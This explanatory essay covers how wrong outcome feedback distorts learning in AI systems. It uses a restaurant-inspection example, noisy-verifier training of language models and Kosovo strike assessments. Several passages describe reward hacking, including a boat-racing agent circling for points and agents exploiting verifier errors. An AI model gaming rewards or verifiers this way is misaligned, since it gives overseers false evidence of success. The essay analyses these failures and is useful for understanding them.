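# What deployed AI systems learn when outcome feedback is systematically wrong

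## What is outcome feedback, and how does it come to be wrong?

Outcome feedback is whatever an organisation records about the result of a decision and later uses to judge or retrain the system behind that decision. A lender records whether a borrower repaid, a hospital records whether a patient developed an infection, and a chatbot company counts how many users pressed the thumbs-up button. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems train on these records so that the next version does more of what worked, and managers and users read them to decide how far to trust the current version.

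Both uses depend on the records being roughly right, but often they are not, and the errors may all be in the same direction. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) contrasts "kind" environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, with "wicked" ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. People who learn in wicked environments tend to form mistaken intuitions, and more experience may not help them. The paper describes people as naive statisticians whose judgements mostly reflect the information they receive, a description that fits a machine-learning model at least as well.

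### One decision, from advice to record

Suppose a city health department oversees five thousand restaurants with a dozen inspectors. It buys a model that scores each restaurant for the risk that its kitchen is unsafe. The model uses features, or measurable facts about each case, such as past violations, complaints, and the age of the building. When a score passes the department's chosen threshold, the system recommends a visit, and an official usually agrees. An inspector goes, orders repairs if she finds faults, and returns some weeks later to mark the kitchen "safe" or "unsafe". Restaurants below the threshold get no visit, and a clerk records them as "safe" unless a customer complains. At the end of the year, the supplier trains a new version of the model on all the records, and the department uses it to plan next year's visits.

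This circle is a feedback loop. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses the term when a model's predictions affect the later training data of that model or another. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the general process. Someone measures the features of a case, a model turns them into a prediction, and a rule, usually a simple threshold, turns the prediction into a decision. An outcome follows, and after a delay the features and the outcome may join the training data as a pair. A decision can change an outcome without creating a loop, because the loop closes only if someone uses the outcome again. If the department filed its inspectors' reports and never opened them, for example, there would be no loop.

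Feedback loops can also correct bias. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender system initially underestimated one group's interests, but lost that bias as it received accurate new observations. The effect of a loop therefore depends heavily on what data is recorded.

The true outcome is what happened, such as whether a kitchen was safe, and the reported outcome is what was recorded. Engineers often call both "ground truth". Google defines the term as "the thing that actually happened" but acknowledges that a university's graduation records may contain mistakes, that instruments may be calibrated differently, and that human raters may judge differently. When a model trains on past cases, the reported outcome of each case is its label. Other systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts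 the system to increase that number. Developers often compute rewards from reported outcomes, such as one point for every thumbs-up, so an error in the report becomes an error in the reward.

Often nobody can record the outcome that matters, so the organisation uses a measurable stand-in, or proxy, such as clicks in place of satisfaction. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also lists re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, a manager's review for job performance, and the cost of care for medical need. The paper recommends the "oracle test", a thought experiment devised by other researchers, in which one imagines a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and considers what worries remain. Many would remain in the restaurant case, because a perfect predictor of the inspectors' marks would have to predict, among other things, which owners hear about visits in advance.

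In most textbooks, a false positive is a wrong prediction, as when a spam filter flags an honest email, but records can also contain false positives and false negatives. When a file sorts results into successes and failures, a false positive is a failure recorded as a success, such as an unsafe kitchen marked "safe", and a false negative is a success recorded as a failure. When the label is an event, such as fraud or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), "positive" means that the event took place, so a false positive is a recorded event that never happened.

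### Four ways the record goes wrong

An inspector may misread a thermometer, or a clerk may tick the wrong box. Such errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the kitchen was really safe, and in a large file they mostly make the pattern fainter. Systematic errors depend on which kitchen it was or on what the system did, and they can create a pattern in the file that does not exist in the kitchens. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) suggests that researchers have paid little attention to label errors, perhaps because they often assume that a proxy differs from the truth by random noise, although studies have found non-random gaps in a variety of settings, such as between arrests and offences.

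Outcome feedback can be wrong because an adversary deceives the person who records it. Suppose a restaurant owner keeps a spotless kitchen for inspectors but prepares most of the food in a cellar they never see. The inspector marks the restaurant "safe" in good faith. Noise would affect honest and dishonest owners alike, but this error occurs where an owner has something to hide. It also changes when the department changes its checks, because the owner has good reason to find out what inspectors look at. Strategic behaviour does not always make the record wrong. Pagan and colleagues distinguish people who change only what the decision-maker can see, such as students who drill for an admission test without becoming better prepared, from people who respond to the same rule by really improving. An owner who buys a new refrigerator because of the inspections has made a real improvement, so the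 record is still correct.

**The person reporting outcomes may gain from good results.** Suppose the head of a district receives a bonus if nine in ten kitchens pass the return visit. The district can reach that target without inventing results, by recording doubtful kitchens as "safe" and letting return visits to hopeless ones slip past the deadline. Misread thermometers produce errors in both directions, but a bonus like this leads to failures being recorded as successes and hardly ever the reverse. These errors are also harder to check, because a colleague on the same bonus may repeat the first mistake, whereas a second thermometer reading can be independent of the first.

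**Results that arrive late or never.** A diner who falls ill may wait weeks for a laboratory result, and many people with an upset stomach tell nobody. If the supplier trains the new model before a result arrives, it uses the clerk's default entry of "safe", which can be wrong only by marking an unsafe restaurant as safe. Results are missing most often for restaurants that the system advised leaving alone, since no inspector visited them. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an outcome is visible only for cases that received a particular decision. In an example from Hogarth and colleagues, an employer sees how well the applicants it hired perform but learns nothing about those it rejected. Data can also be lost when people stop using a system. If a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers and they give up on it, as Pagan and colleagues describe, the remaining recordings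 come from the people it already serves well.

**The system's own action can change the result it learns from.** Suppose the model flags a filthy kitchen, the inspector orders a deep clean, and the kitchen is safe when she returns. Every entry in the file is accurate, but the file now pairs the features of a dangerous kitchen with the label "safe". A model that trains on many such pairs will tend to give the next filthy kitchen a low risk score and advise against a visit. The department needed to know how the kitchen would have fared without the visit, and nobody observed that. Unlike measurement noise, this error can occur even when the records match what happened.

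Research on performative prediction studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, covers both forecasts that make themselves wrong and forecasts that fulfil themselves. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic forecast that makes itself wrong because drivers who hear of a coming jam may take another road. Hogarth and colleagues describe a self-fulfilling case, that of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and carried the disease from one to the next on his hands, so his predictions proved highly accurate.

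An action can also change how people record a result. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) points out that a physician who selects a treatment also influences the recorded costs and diagnoses, so the error in the record may differ between treatments. The same would happen in restaurant inspections if inspectors looked harder at kitchens the model had flagged and therefore recorded more faults there.

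The four sources of error can easily occur together. For example, when a result is slow to arrive, someone may guess optimistically in the meantime, and that person's bonus may depend on the outcome.

### What learns from the record

A wrong record can change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets. It can also change the thresholds, budgets and other arrangements that an organisation puts around the model, or how much users rely on the model. All of these are learning in a loose sense, and they can happen separately.

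Weights change only when a model is retrained, and many deployed models do not retrain automatically. Medical devices are the clearest case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*. Manufacturers generally lock such models once they are on the market, and any later change requires controlled validation. The FDA lets manufacturers set out permitted changes in advance, but *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans for only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve locked versions, as *A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports.

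Much the same is true of agents, which use a language model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Most run on models with frozen weights, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, add that retraining may make a model lose old abilities and that every update requires new safety tests.

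A system can still learn when its model's weights are frozen. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes memory systems for agents, connected a frozen model to an external store of written lessons and had it attempt simulated bank customer-service tasks four times each. After each attempt, the agent received a single verdict, correct or incorrect, and wrote itself a lesson. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without the memory. The verdicts were reliable by design, so the test did not measure the damage that wrong ones would do. But the agent marks failed approaches as things to avoid, so a false negative would lead it to mark a sound method the same way.

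The organisation that uses a model can respond to a record without changing the model. The health department might raise its threshold for visits, or move inspectors out of a district where few kitchens are recorded as unsafe. An organisation can also decline to release a retrained model, as Afdideh and colleagues demonstrated with a model that predicts sepsis. They retrained it on a large batch of data after corrupting both the labels and the patient measurements, and the share of sepsis cases it caught in a separate, fixed test set fell from 82% to 43%. A rule requiring at least 65% then blocked its release. The minimum was only illustrative and the corruption was extreme, but the example shows that an organisation can keep a model out of use after the model has learned from bad data.

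People also learn from outcome feedback, as experiments on advice show. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Those who never saw the answers still followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time, and followed the always-right one no more readily. Reliance tended to start high and to fall only when people saw evidence of error. The experiments compared true feedback with none, so the effect of false feedback has to be inferred, but a record that hides failures withholds the evidence that lowered people's trust.

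Even accurate feedback may not change users' behaviour. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes users whose stated beliefs about an AI system do not change after feedback, users whose beliefs change too little, and users whose beliefs change but who rely on the system as much as before. Surveying users' trust is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often they take the system's advice.

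Evidence about one of these learners does not show what happened to the others. If an auditor finds that a quarter of the health department's "safe" marks are false, she still has to show that the error reached the model. That would mean showing that the supplier trained on those marks and that the new version scores dangerous kitchens lower than it would have with correct ones. She would look at thresholds and staffing to assess the effect on the department. To assess the effect on the officials, she would look at how often they overrule the system and whether that rate fell as the reports improved. She might find that the supplier had not changed the model in three years, but that the officials had stopped questioning it.

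## When does wrong feedback slow learning, and when does it teach the wrong thing?

Suppose the health department has two ways of dealing with a dirty kitchen. Action A, closing the restaurant until a contractor has cleaned it, makes the kitchen safe 60% of the time. Action B, a warning letter, works 30% of the time. The department does not know these figures, so it tries both actions, records a month later whether each kitchen is safe, and increasingly chooses the action with the better record.

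Suppose first that the inspectors who make the return visits are in a hurry. They pass every safe kitchen, but they also pass 70% of the unsafe ones. Of every 100 closures, 60 succeed and the inspectors record 28 of the 40 failures as successes, so A's recorded success rate is 88%. Of every 100 letters, 30 succeed and the inspectors record 49 of the 70 failures as successes, so B's recorded rate is 79%. Both rates are far too high, but A is still ahead, and a department that follows the record will eventually settle on A. This will take longer because the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 9. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, the department needs nearly seven times as many cases to be equally sure which action is better.

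Suppose instead that the inspectors take their time and judge every closed restaurant correctly, but owners who received a letter report on their own repairs. If 70% of the owners whose kitchens are still unsafe claim success, closure (A) shows a 60% success rate and a letter (B) shows 79%, so the department switches to letters. Its reported success rate rises, but the share of kitchens it makes safe falls from 60% to 30%. Collecting more cases would only make the department more confident in the wrong action.

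Over 100 closures and 100 letters, the owners make 49 false entries and the hurried inspectors make 77, yet the owners' record is the harmful one. The harm depends on how the errors are divided between the two actions.

### Random errors and Youden's index

The hurried inspectors' errors all go in one direction, but they still count as random because every unsafe kitchen had the same 70% chance of passing, whatever the department had done. The owners' errors are systematic because they depend on what the department did. They are also exploitable, because the department can cause more of them by sending more letters, which raises its recorded success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatically computed rewards, draws the same distinctions, which it takes from experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

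A short calculation shows why random errors leave the ranking alone. Let s be an action's true success rate. Let t be the share of true successes that the record shows as successes, and f the share of failures that it shows as successes, which is the false-positive rate. Reported successes come partly from real ones, t × s, and partly from failures, f × (1 − s). Adding the two and collecting the terms in s gives:

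reported success rate = f + (t − f) × s

The difference t − f is Youden's index, or J. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the same line gives the expected reported reward, which is the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward. For the hurried inspectors, t is 1 and f is 0.7, so J is 0.3 and A's reported success rate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 88%.

When a learner compares two actions, f appears in both reported rates and cancels, so the reported gap is J times the true gap. In the example, that is 0.3 × 30, or 9 points. Any J above zero preserves the order of the two actions. If J is zero, both show the same rate and the learner can't use the record to choose between them. If J is below zero, the order reverses. For example, if inspectors passed 60% of unsafe kitchens and only 50% of safe ones, J would be −0.1, and the reported rates would be 54% for closures and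 57% for letters.

J differs from accuracy. If 95% of the kitchens in a district are safe, an inspector who marks every kitchen "safe" without checking is right 95% of the time but has a J of zero.

### What happens over a long course of training

The calculation so far describes a single comparison, but a system in training makes many small adjustments, and each one changes the actions it will try next. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how random errors affect the whole course of training for a method developers use to improve language models at mathematics and programming.

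In this method, the model writes several answers to one problem. A verifier, a program or model that checks answers, gives each a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the verifier is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. It then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

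Rad and colleagues simplify by sorting answers into good and bad. Let w be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a certain problem. If the verifier makes only random errors, a good answer's score exceeds a bad one's by J/σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The false-positive rate drops out when GRPO subtracts the average, just as it cancelled in the comparison of closures and letters. Putting that gap into the update rule gives an equation for how fast w changes:

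rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether w rises or falls. When J is above zero, w falls towards zero and the model ends up answering correctly. When J is zero, w has no systematic drift and changes only because the model's answers are sampled at random. When J is below zero, w rises towards one and the model learns to give wrong answers.

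The terms in w and 1 − w appear because the algorithm learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones, so it learns little from a group in which nearly all the answers are wrong or nearly all are right. A model that never produces a correct answer to a problem cannot learn to solve it this way, however good the verifier is. With a perfect verifier, progress is fastest on problems that the model gets right about half the time.

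The paper summarises this as "rate, not fate". With J at 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier but tends toward the same accuracy. The result concerns only whether answers are correct. If a problem has several correct solutions, the equations predict that the model will converge on whichever it favoured at the start and abandon the rest, even with a perfect verifier.

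To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program through its tests and then flipped some of the verdicts, at rates they chose. They trained for two passes through the data and repeated each condition five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs refused a reward | J | Problems solved after training |
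|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The directions match the theory's predictions, but the speed of the collapse in the last row does not. With J so close to zero, the equation implies a slow decline, yet the model lost nearly all its ability in the time that training at a J of 0.3 took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. A failing model may write longer and longer answers, and their software gave no reward to answers past the length limit, which would have lowered J further.

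The two rows with J at 0.3 also differ, with false positives doing more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite their formulas for the last stage of training in support, but those formulas predict the opposite, that learning finishes faster without false negatives. σ explains the difference better. At the start, about 87% of the answers were wrong. When 70% of wrong answers earn a reward, rewards are common and vary a lot for reasons unrelated to correctness, so σ is large and J/σ is small. When only correct answers can earn a reward, rewards are rare and σ is small. With the starting figures, the equation gives a push towards correct answers that is about 2.3 times as strong in the second case. It also implies that the two kinds of error would do equal damage once half the answers were right, and that false negatives would do more after that. False positives may therefore be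 worse mainly on problems that a model usually fails, though one small gap in one experiment is not enough to establish this.

The claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged is less secure than the claim about direction. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one, so a developer with a fixed budget would have ended up with a worse model. Developers also often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles somewhere between the original model and a perfect one, at a point that depends on J. With the penalty, random errors therefore lower the final accuracy however long training lasts.

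Other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that some models can tolerate a lot of random error, and that J is a poor predictor of how a given model will do. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts at worst slow progress. Another group improved a mathematics model by 21 points with rewards assigned at random, although J was zero and the theory predicts no improvement. Researchers still disagree about why. Training may have strengthened habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before.

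### When the errors depend on the action

With the dishonest owners, the record of closures has an f of 0 and a J of 1, while the record of letters has an f of 0.7 and a J of 0.3. The two false-positive rates no longer cancel, and false reports add 49 points to the letters' success rate, which is more than the 30 points by which closures are really better. Letters look better than closures whenever owners misreport more than 43% of their failures.

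An auditor who calculated a single J for the whole department would miss this. If the department used the two actions equally often, 49 of its 110 failures would appear as successes, and its overall J would be about 0.55. By the rule for random errors, the department could learn from this record slowly but safely, when in fact the record would lead it to the worse action.

J also changes as the department learns. Suppose that at first it sends letters in only 5 cases out of 100. About 6% of all failures then appear as successes, and J is 0.94. The letters look good, so the department sends more of them. By the time it sends them in every case, J has fallen to 0.3, even though the verifier's rules have not changed. An exploitable error can be rare at first because the learner has not yet found it, so a low error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

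Verifiers that judge language models' answers can deteriorate in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, which worked without a reference solution, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. This was measured outside training, so it shows how error rates vary with the model being judged, but not that a model learned to cause the change.

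Some systematic errors cannot be exploited. Suppose careless inspectors in one district pass 70% of unsafe kitchens, whether the department closed them or sent a letter. The errors depend on the case, because they happen only in that district. But closures still have the better record there, and the department cannot move restaurants into the district to improve its figures, so it would still choose the right action in each place. It would go wrong if it compared districts, for example to decide where to cut inspections, because the one with careless inspectors would look the cleanest. Whether the errors do harm therefore depends on what the learner compares.

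For a language model, an exploitable error might be a verifier's acceptance of any answer containing a certain word. Whether the model exploits the error depends on whether it ever writes the word by chance and how much reward it gains when it does. Gupta and Joshi read the evidence as showing that exploitable errors stall training or make it collapse, while systematic errors that a model cannot trigger tend to erode accuracy gradually or have limited effects. They also note that no theory like Rad and colleagues' exists yet for exploitable errors. The rule about the sign of J applies only to random errors, so it doesn't cover the cases with the worst outcomes.

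### Why more data does not help

Many deployed systems, including the department's risk model, do not try actions and collect rewards but learn from a file of labelled past cases. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived what such a model learns when the labels are wrong. Their formula has the same form as the one for rewards, except that f and J may now differ from case to case:

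probability of a positive label = f(case) + J(case) × true probability

"Positive" means that the file records the kitchen as unsafe, and f is the chance that a safe kitchen gets that label. With enough data, a flexible model converges on the left-hand side, the probability of the report. More data makes it better at predicting what the inspectors will write. Recovering the true probability requires f and J, which the file alone does not contain.

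Whether this matters depends on how the department uses the score. Suppose safe and unsafe kitchens of the same kind are equally likely to get the wrong label, and that this chance is always below one half. Menon and colleagues prove that the label a kitchen is more likely to receive is then also the one more likely to be true, even if the chance of error varies from one kind of kitchen to another. Cut-offs other than 50% do shift. If the department wants to visit every kitchen with at least a 20% risk of being unsafe, it needs a cut-off on the reported scale of 26% where a tenth of the labels are wrong and 38% where three tenths are wrong, so no single cut-off works for both.

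Wrong labels can also change the order of the scores. A kitchen with a true risk of 5% scores 32% if 30% of the labels in its group are wrong, while a kitchen with a true risk of 25% and accurate records scores 25%. An inspector working down the list would visit the safer kitchen first. If f and J are the same for every kitchen, the order stays the same, for the same reason that closures stayed ahead of letters.

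Some errors that are more likely in some cases than in others are fairly harmless. People labeling data tend to make most of their mistakes on borderline cases. Menon and colleagues show that, with some further conditions, such mistakes preserve the ranking of cases by how likely they are to belong to a given class. They tested this on images of handwritten sixes and sevens. After removing the most ambiguous images, they flipped labels more often the closer an image lay to the boundary between the two digits. With 30% of the training labels wrong, a standard linear model still classified 94% of new images correctly, so the share of wrong labels alone doesn't show how much harm they do.

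Wrong feedback can also cause errors that more data will not fix. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures how clearly the reported labels favour the correct answer in each kind of case, relative to the true labels. The measure is zero where the reported labels favour a different answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that if there are two possible answers and the measure is zero in 10% of cases, then for any learning method there is some situation in which it makes at least 5 percentage points more errors than the best possible classifier, however much data it has. No method can identify the misleading cases from the labels, and even a method given a list of them could only guess at their answers.

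They also prove that ignoring the problem and training as if every label were correct is close to the best that any method can guarantee in the worst case. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this approach loses at most 10 points in this example, compared with the unavoidable 5. The result applies to methods that use only the reported labels, with no information about how the errors arise. A department that knows its letters go unchecked, or has re-inspected some of the kitchens, is in a better position. The later discussion of audits covers how to use such knowledge.

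### When the learner can reach the faulty reports

Unlike a model that only classifies past cases, an agent that acts in the world can affect how often it encounters cases with wrong feedback. It may learn to seek out those cases without any intention to deceive. In a well-known example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score even though it lost every race.

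*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a general mathematical model of such cases. The agent moves between states, which are the situations it can be in. Each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns that into the reward the agent observes. In most states the two are equal, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an ideal agent that knows how its world works.

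Their first result is an impossibility theorem, which shows that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs any world with a second one in which the true rewards are reversed, so that the best states become the worst, and a corruption function reverses them again before the agent observes them. The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way in both. Because the true rewards are opposite, behavior that does well in one world does badly in the other.

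The theorem makes the very strong assumption that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. The health department would have to seriously consider that its inspectors systematically call filthy kitchens clean and clean ones filthy. In practice, people usually know something about how reports relate to the truth, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is unsurprising without such knowledge. The theorem is useful because it shows that this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the rewards.

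Their second result is more worrying because it holds even under conditions that favor the agent. At most a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds of this kind with only two corrupt states in which an ordinary agent still does almost as badly as possible. The agent visits every state, then stays in the one with the highest observed reward. If 100 states might be corrupt, it can end up earning a hundredth of the reward available at each step. A more sophisticated agent, which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, can fail just as badly, because it allows for some high rewards being false but has no way to find out which.

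In both cases, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the reports from the lagoon are false, it has no other reports about the lagoon. Everitt and colleagues therefore examine what happens when an agent can learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance from a person who evaluates it at a distance. If at most q of the places from which the agent can observe are corrupt, it can learn every true reward, provided it can observe each state either from one place known to be sound or from more than 2q places. With one corrupt place, observing each state from three places is enough, because a majority of the reports must be right.

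The health department could get reliable feedback from an inspector who checks restaurants that received letters. A vote among several reporters is riskier, since it works only if most of them are honest and accurate. Three district officers who are offered the same bonus may all make the same mistake, and so may AI systems that judge the work of other AI systems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, made such similar errors that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones.

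### People who learn from the wrong results

The officials who read the department's reports also learn from them, and their own abilities can change as they rely on the system more or less. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never saw the right answers kept following a bad assistant. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models mathematically what might happen over a longer period.

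The model has two variables, a person's skill at a task and the share of the work she hands over to an AI system. Her skill grows when she does the work herself and decays when she does not. She hands over more when the AI seems to perform better than she does, and less when it seems to perform worse. If the share were fixed, her skill would settle at a single level. Because the share changes with how well each seems to perform, in the long run she either becomes highly skilled and stops delegating or loses her skill and delegates everything, depending on where she starts.

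Huang and Vishnoi consider a person who overrates an AI's skill, as she might if its failures were wrongly recorded as successes. She keeps delegating in situations where an accurate comparison would have made her stop, and more starting points lead to lost skill.

In their standard settings, skill runs from 0 to 1, and both the person and the AI start at 0.5. If the person judges the AI correctly and starts by handing over a quarter of her work, she ends up highly skilled and working alone. If she believes the AI's skill is 0.7, then from the same start she comes to depend fully on a system that still performs at 0.5. A temporary misjudgment can therefore have a lasting effect, because by the time she learns how good the AI is, she may be less skilled than it is. Underrating the AI has the opposite effect on skill, though a person who ignores good advice performs worse in the meantime.

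Correct feedback does not guarantee the better outcome. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an AI that really is more capable also leads more people to depend on it. They intend the model to describe general patterns and have not fitted it to data from people, so it shows how false reports could cause a loss of skill but does not estimate how often they do.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a result that is broadly true. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had participants command a fleet in a naval game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend their carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes and received a score at the end. Each played six games, and the analysis covered 26 people.

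Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence and less on the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending them all immediately. After a bad game, players who didn't change their defence often delayed their attack instead, departing from the advice that had contributed less to the loss. After the heaviest defeats, players tended to shift towards more cautious strategies, although the more successful defence was less cautious.

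Players cannot tell from a single score at the end of a game which of a dozen decisions lost it, or which adviser was to blame. Parakh and Feigh attribute the misplaced corrections to this delay in feedback. But their experiment had no comparison group that received feedback after each decision, and players could watch a running score during the game. The same pattern might have appeared without any delay if people who have just lost prefer to keep something in reserve.

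## How inflated are military reports of strike results, and do they reach AI systems?

The players in that naval game received a true score, but commanders in a real war have to estimate the results of their strikes, usually from a distance and often against an enemy who wants them to get it wrong. The armed forces call this estimate battle damage assessment, and any system that advised on targets or weapons would have to learn from it. Disputes about these assessments are unusually well documented because rival services, governments and journalists have all had reasons to check one another's figures.

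### How analysts assess a strike

Assessing a strike usually begins with a mission report, in which the crew describe what they attacked and what they saw. Intelligence analysts compare it with other evidence, such as cockpit video, satellite or drone images from before and after the strike, intercepted signals, and accounts from people on the ground. They then judge whether the weapon damaged the target, whether the target still works, and whether the larger system it belongs to still works. For example, a damaged radar station may be working again the next day, and even if it isn't, the air defences may manage without it.

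The US military has long been unhappy with its battle damage assessments. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) describes a Pentagon programme that spent several years trying to improve them. The Defense Department's own report on the 1991 Gulf War had called the process "slow and inadequate", and similar complaints followed the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In a 2002 exercise in South Korea, analysts relied almost entirely on images, although the simulation could supply reports from more than 50 other kinds of source. Incompatible message formats delayed mission reports by 24 hours. Many of the staff were temporary reinforcements with no training in the work. There was also a standing conflict over drones and satellites, because planners wanted to use the ones that could check past strikes to find new targets.

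Diehl and Sloan also noticed that commanders had begun to accept a computer model's prediction of the damage from a precision weapon without waiting for anyone to check the actual damage. This saves time, and the prediction may usually be right. But if it is recorded as the result, any model later trained on those records will have another model's prediction as its label. Weapons that fail in ways the first model does not predict will appear to have worked.

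Delays and untrained staff leave gaps in the record without obviously exaggerating success, but other problems do exaggerate it. A pilot several kilometres up may mistake a decoy for a tank, or a burnt-out tank for a working one, and two crews may each claim the same vehicle. An officer whose campaign is supposed to be succeeding has little reason to question a high count. Ground surveys can have the opposite bias. If the enemy tows away a tank that a bomb wrecked, inspectors who arrive later find no wreck, so a true claim looks false.

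### Kosovo, 1999

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make it withdraw from Kosovo, a province where its forces were driving out the Albanian majority. Vehicles in the field were hard to hit. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Army, reports that cloud covered at least half the sky for 72% of the campaign. Pilots generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid air defences. Because the Yugoslav army faced no ground invasion, it could scatter its vehicles among trees and villages.

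The day after the two sides signed a military agreement, the Pentagon released a chart listing about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 guns and mortars. It did not show whether these had been destroyed, damaged or merely attacked, but the defence secretary, William Cohen, spoke of "destroying" them. The commander of the Yugoslav forces in Kosovo admitted losing 13 tanks. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered a review.

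A team of about 35 people visited 429 locations in July, and a larger staff then compared the pilots' reports with other evidence. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the results for tanks and self-propelled guns, which look alike from the air. Pilots reported 181 successful strikes. The team found 26 wrecks on site and accepted another 67 strikes based on other evidence. It classed 19 reports as duplicates and nine as hits on decoys, and it could not confirm the remaining 60.

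The success rate depends almost entirely on what one accepts as proof:

| What counts as a success | Strikes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any hit that a pilot reported | 181 of 181 | 100% |
| Any report except known duplicates and decoys | 153 of 181 | 85% |
| A wreck on site, or a report with other supporting evidence | 93 of 181 | 51% |
| A wreck on site | 26 of 181 | 14% |

The choice of denominator is also debatable. Duplicate reports are clerical errors rather than missed strikes, and removing them raises the last two rates to 57% and 16%. The 60 unconfirmed reports matter more. Someone preparing data for a model might well drop them, reasonably, because they have no label. That would leave 93 successes and nine decoys, a success rate of 91%, which is further from the wreck count than NATO's own figure.

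None of these percentages is Youden's index (J). The list contains only strikes that pilots reported as hits, so it shows only how many of those claims survived checking. Calculating J also requires knowing how often pilots reported a miss when they had destroyed something.

NATO's total of 93 was also a count of "successful strikes" rather than destroyed tanks. Nardulli and colleagues explain that a strike was successful if an aircraft had delivered its weapon on what appeared to be a valid target and at least two sources agreed. One of those sources could be the pilot's own report. Under that definition, a bomb that landed close to a real tank without damaging it might count as a success.

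In May 2000 *Newsweek* put the losses much lower, at 14 tanks, 18 armoured carriers and 20 artillery pieces. It had obtained a draft report by the team that visited the sites. According to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing*, the magazine reported that investigators had found evidence for just 58 of 744 "confirmed" strikes. *Newsweek* also accused the US Air Force of suppressing the draft.

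The figure of 14 counts only tanks, while the Pentagon's 120 also included self-propelled guns, so the two contradict each other less than they seemed to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), which set out the Air Force side of the argument, points out that the team found 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, the same 26 wrecks that NATO had announced eight months earlier. The fair comparison is therefore between 26 and 120. The article also argues that the survey could never have produced a full count, because its purpose was to study how well the munitions had worked and because by July the sites were between four weeks and about three months old.

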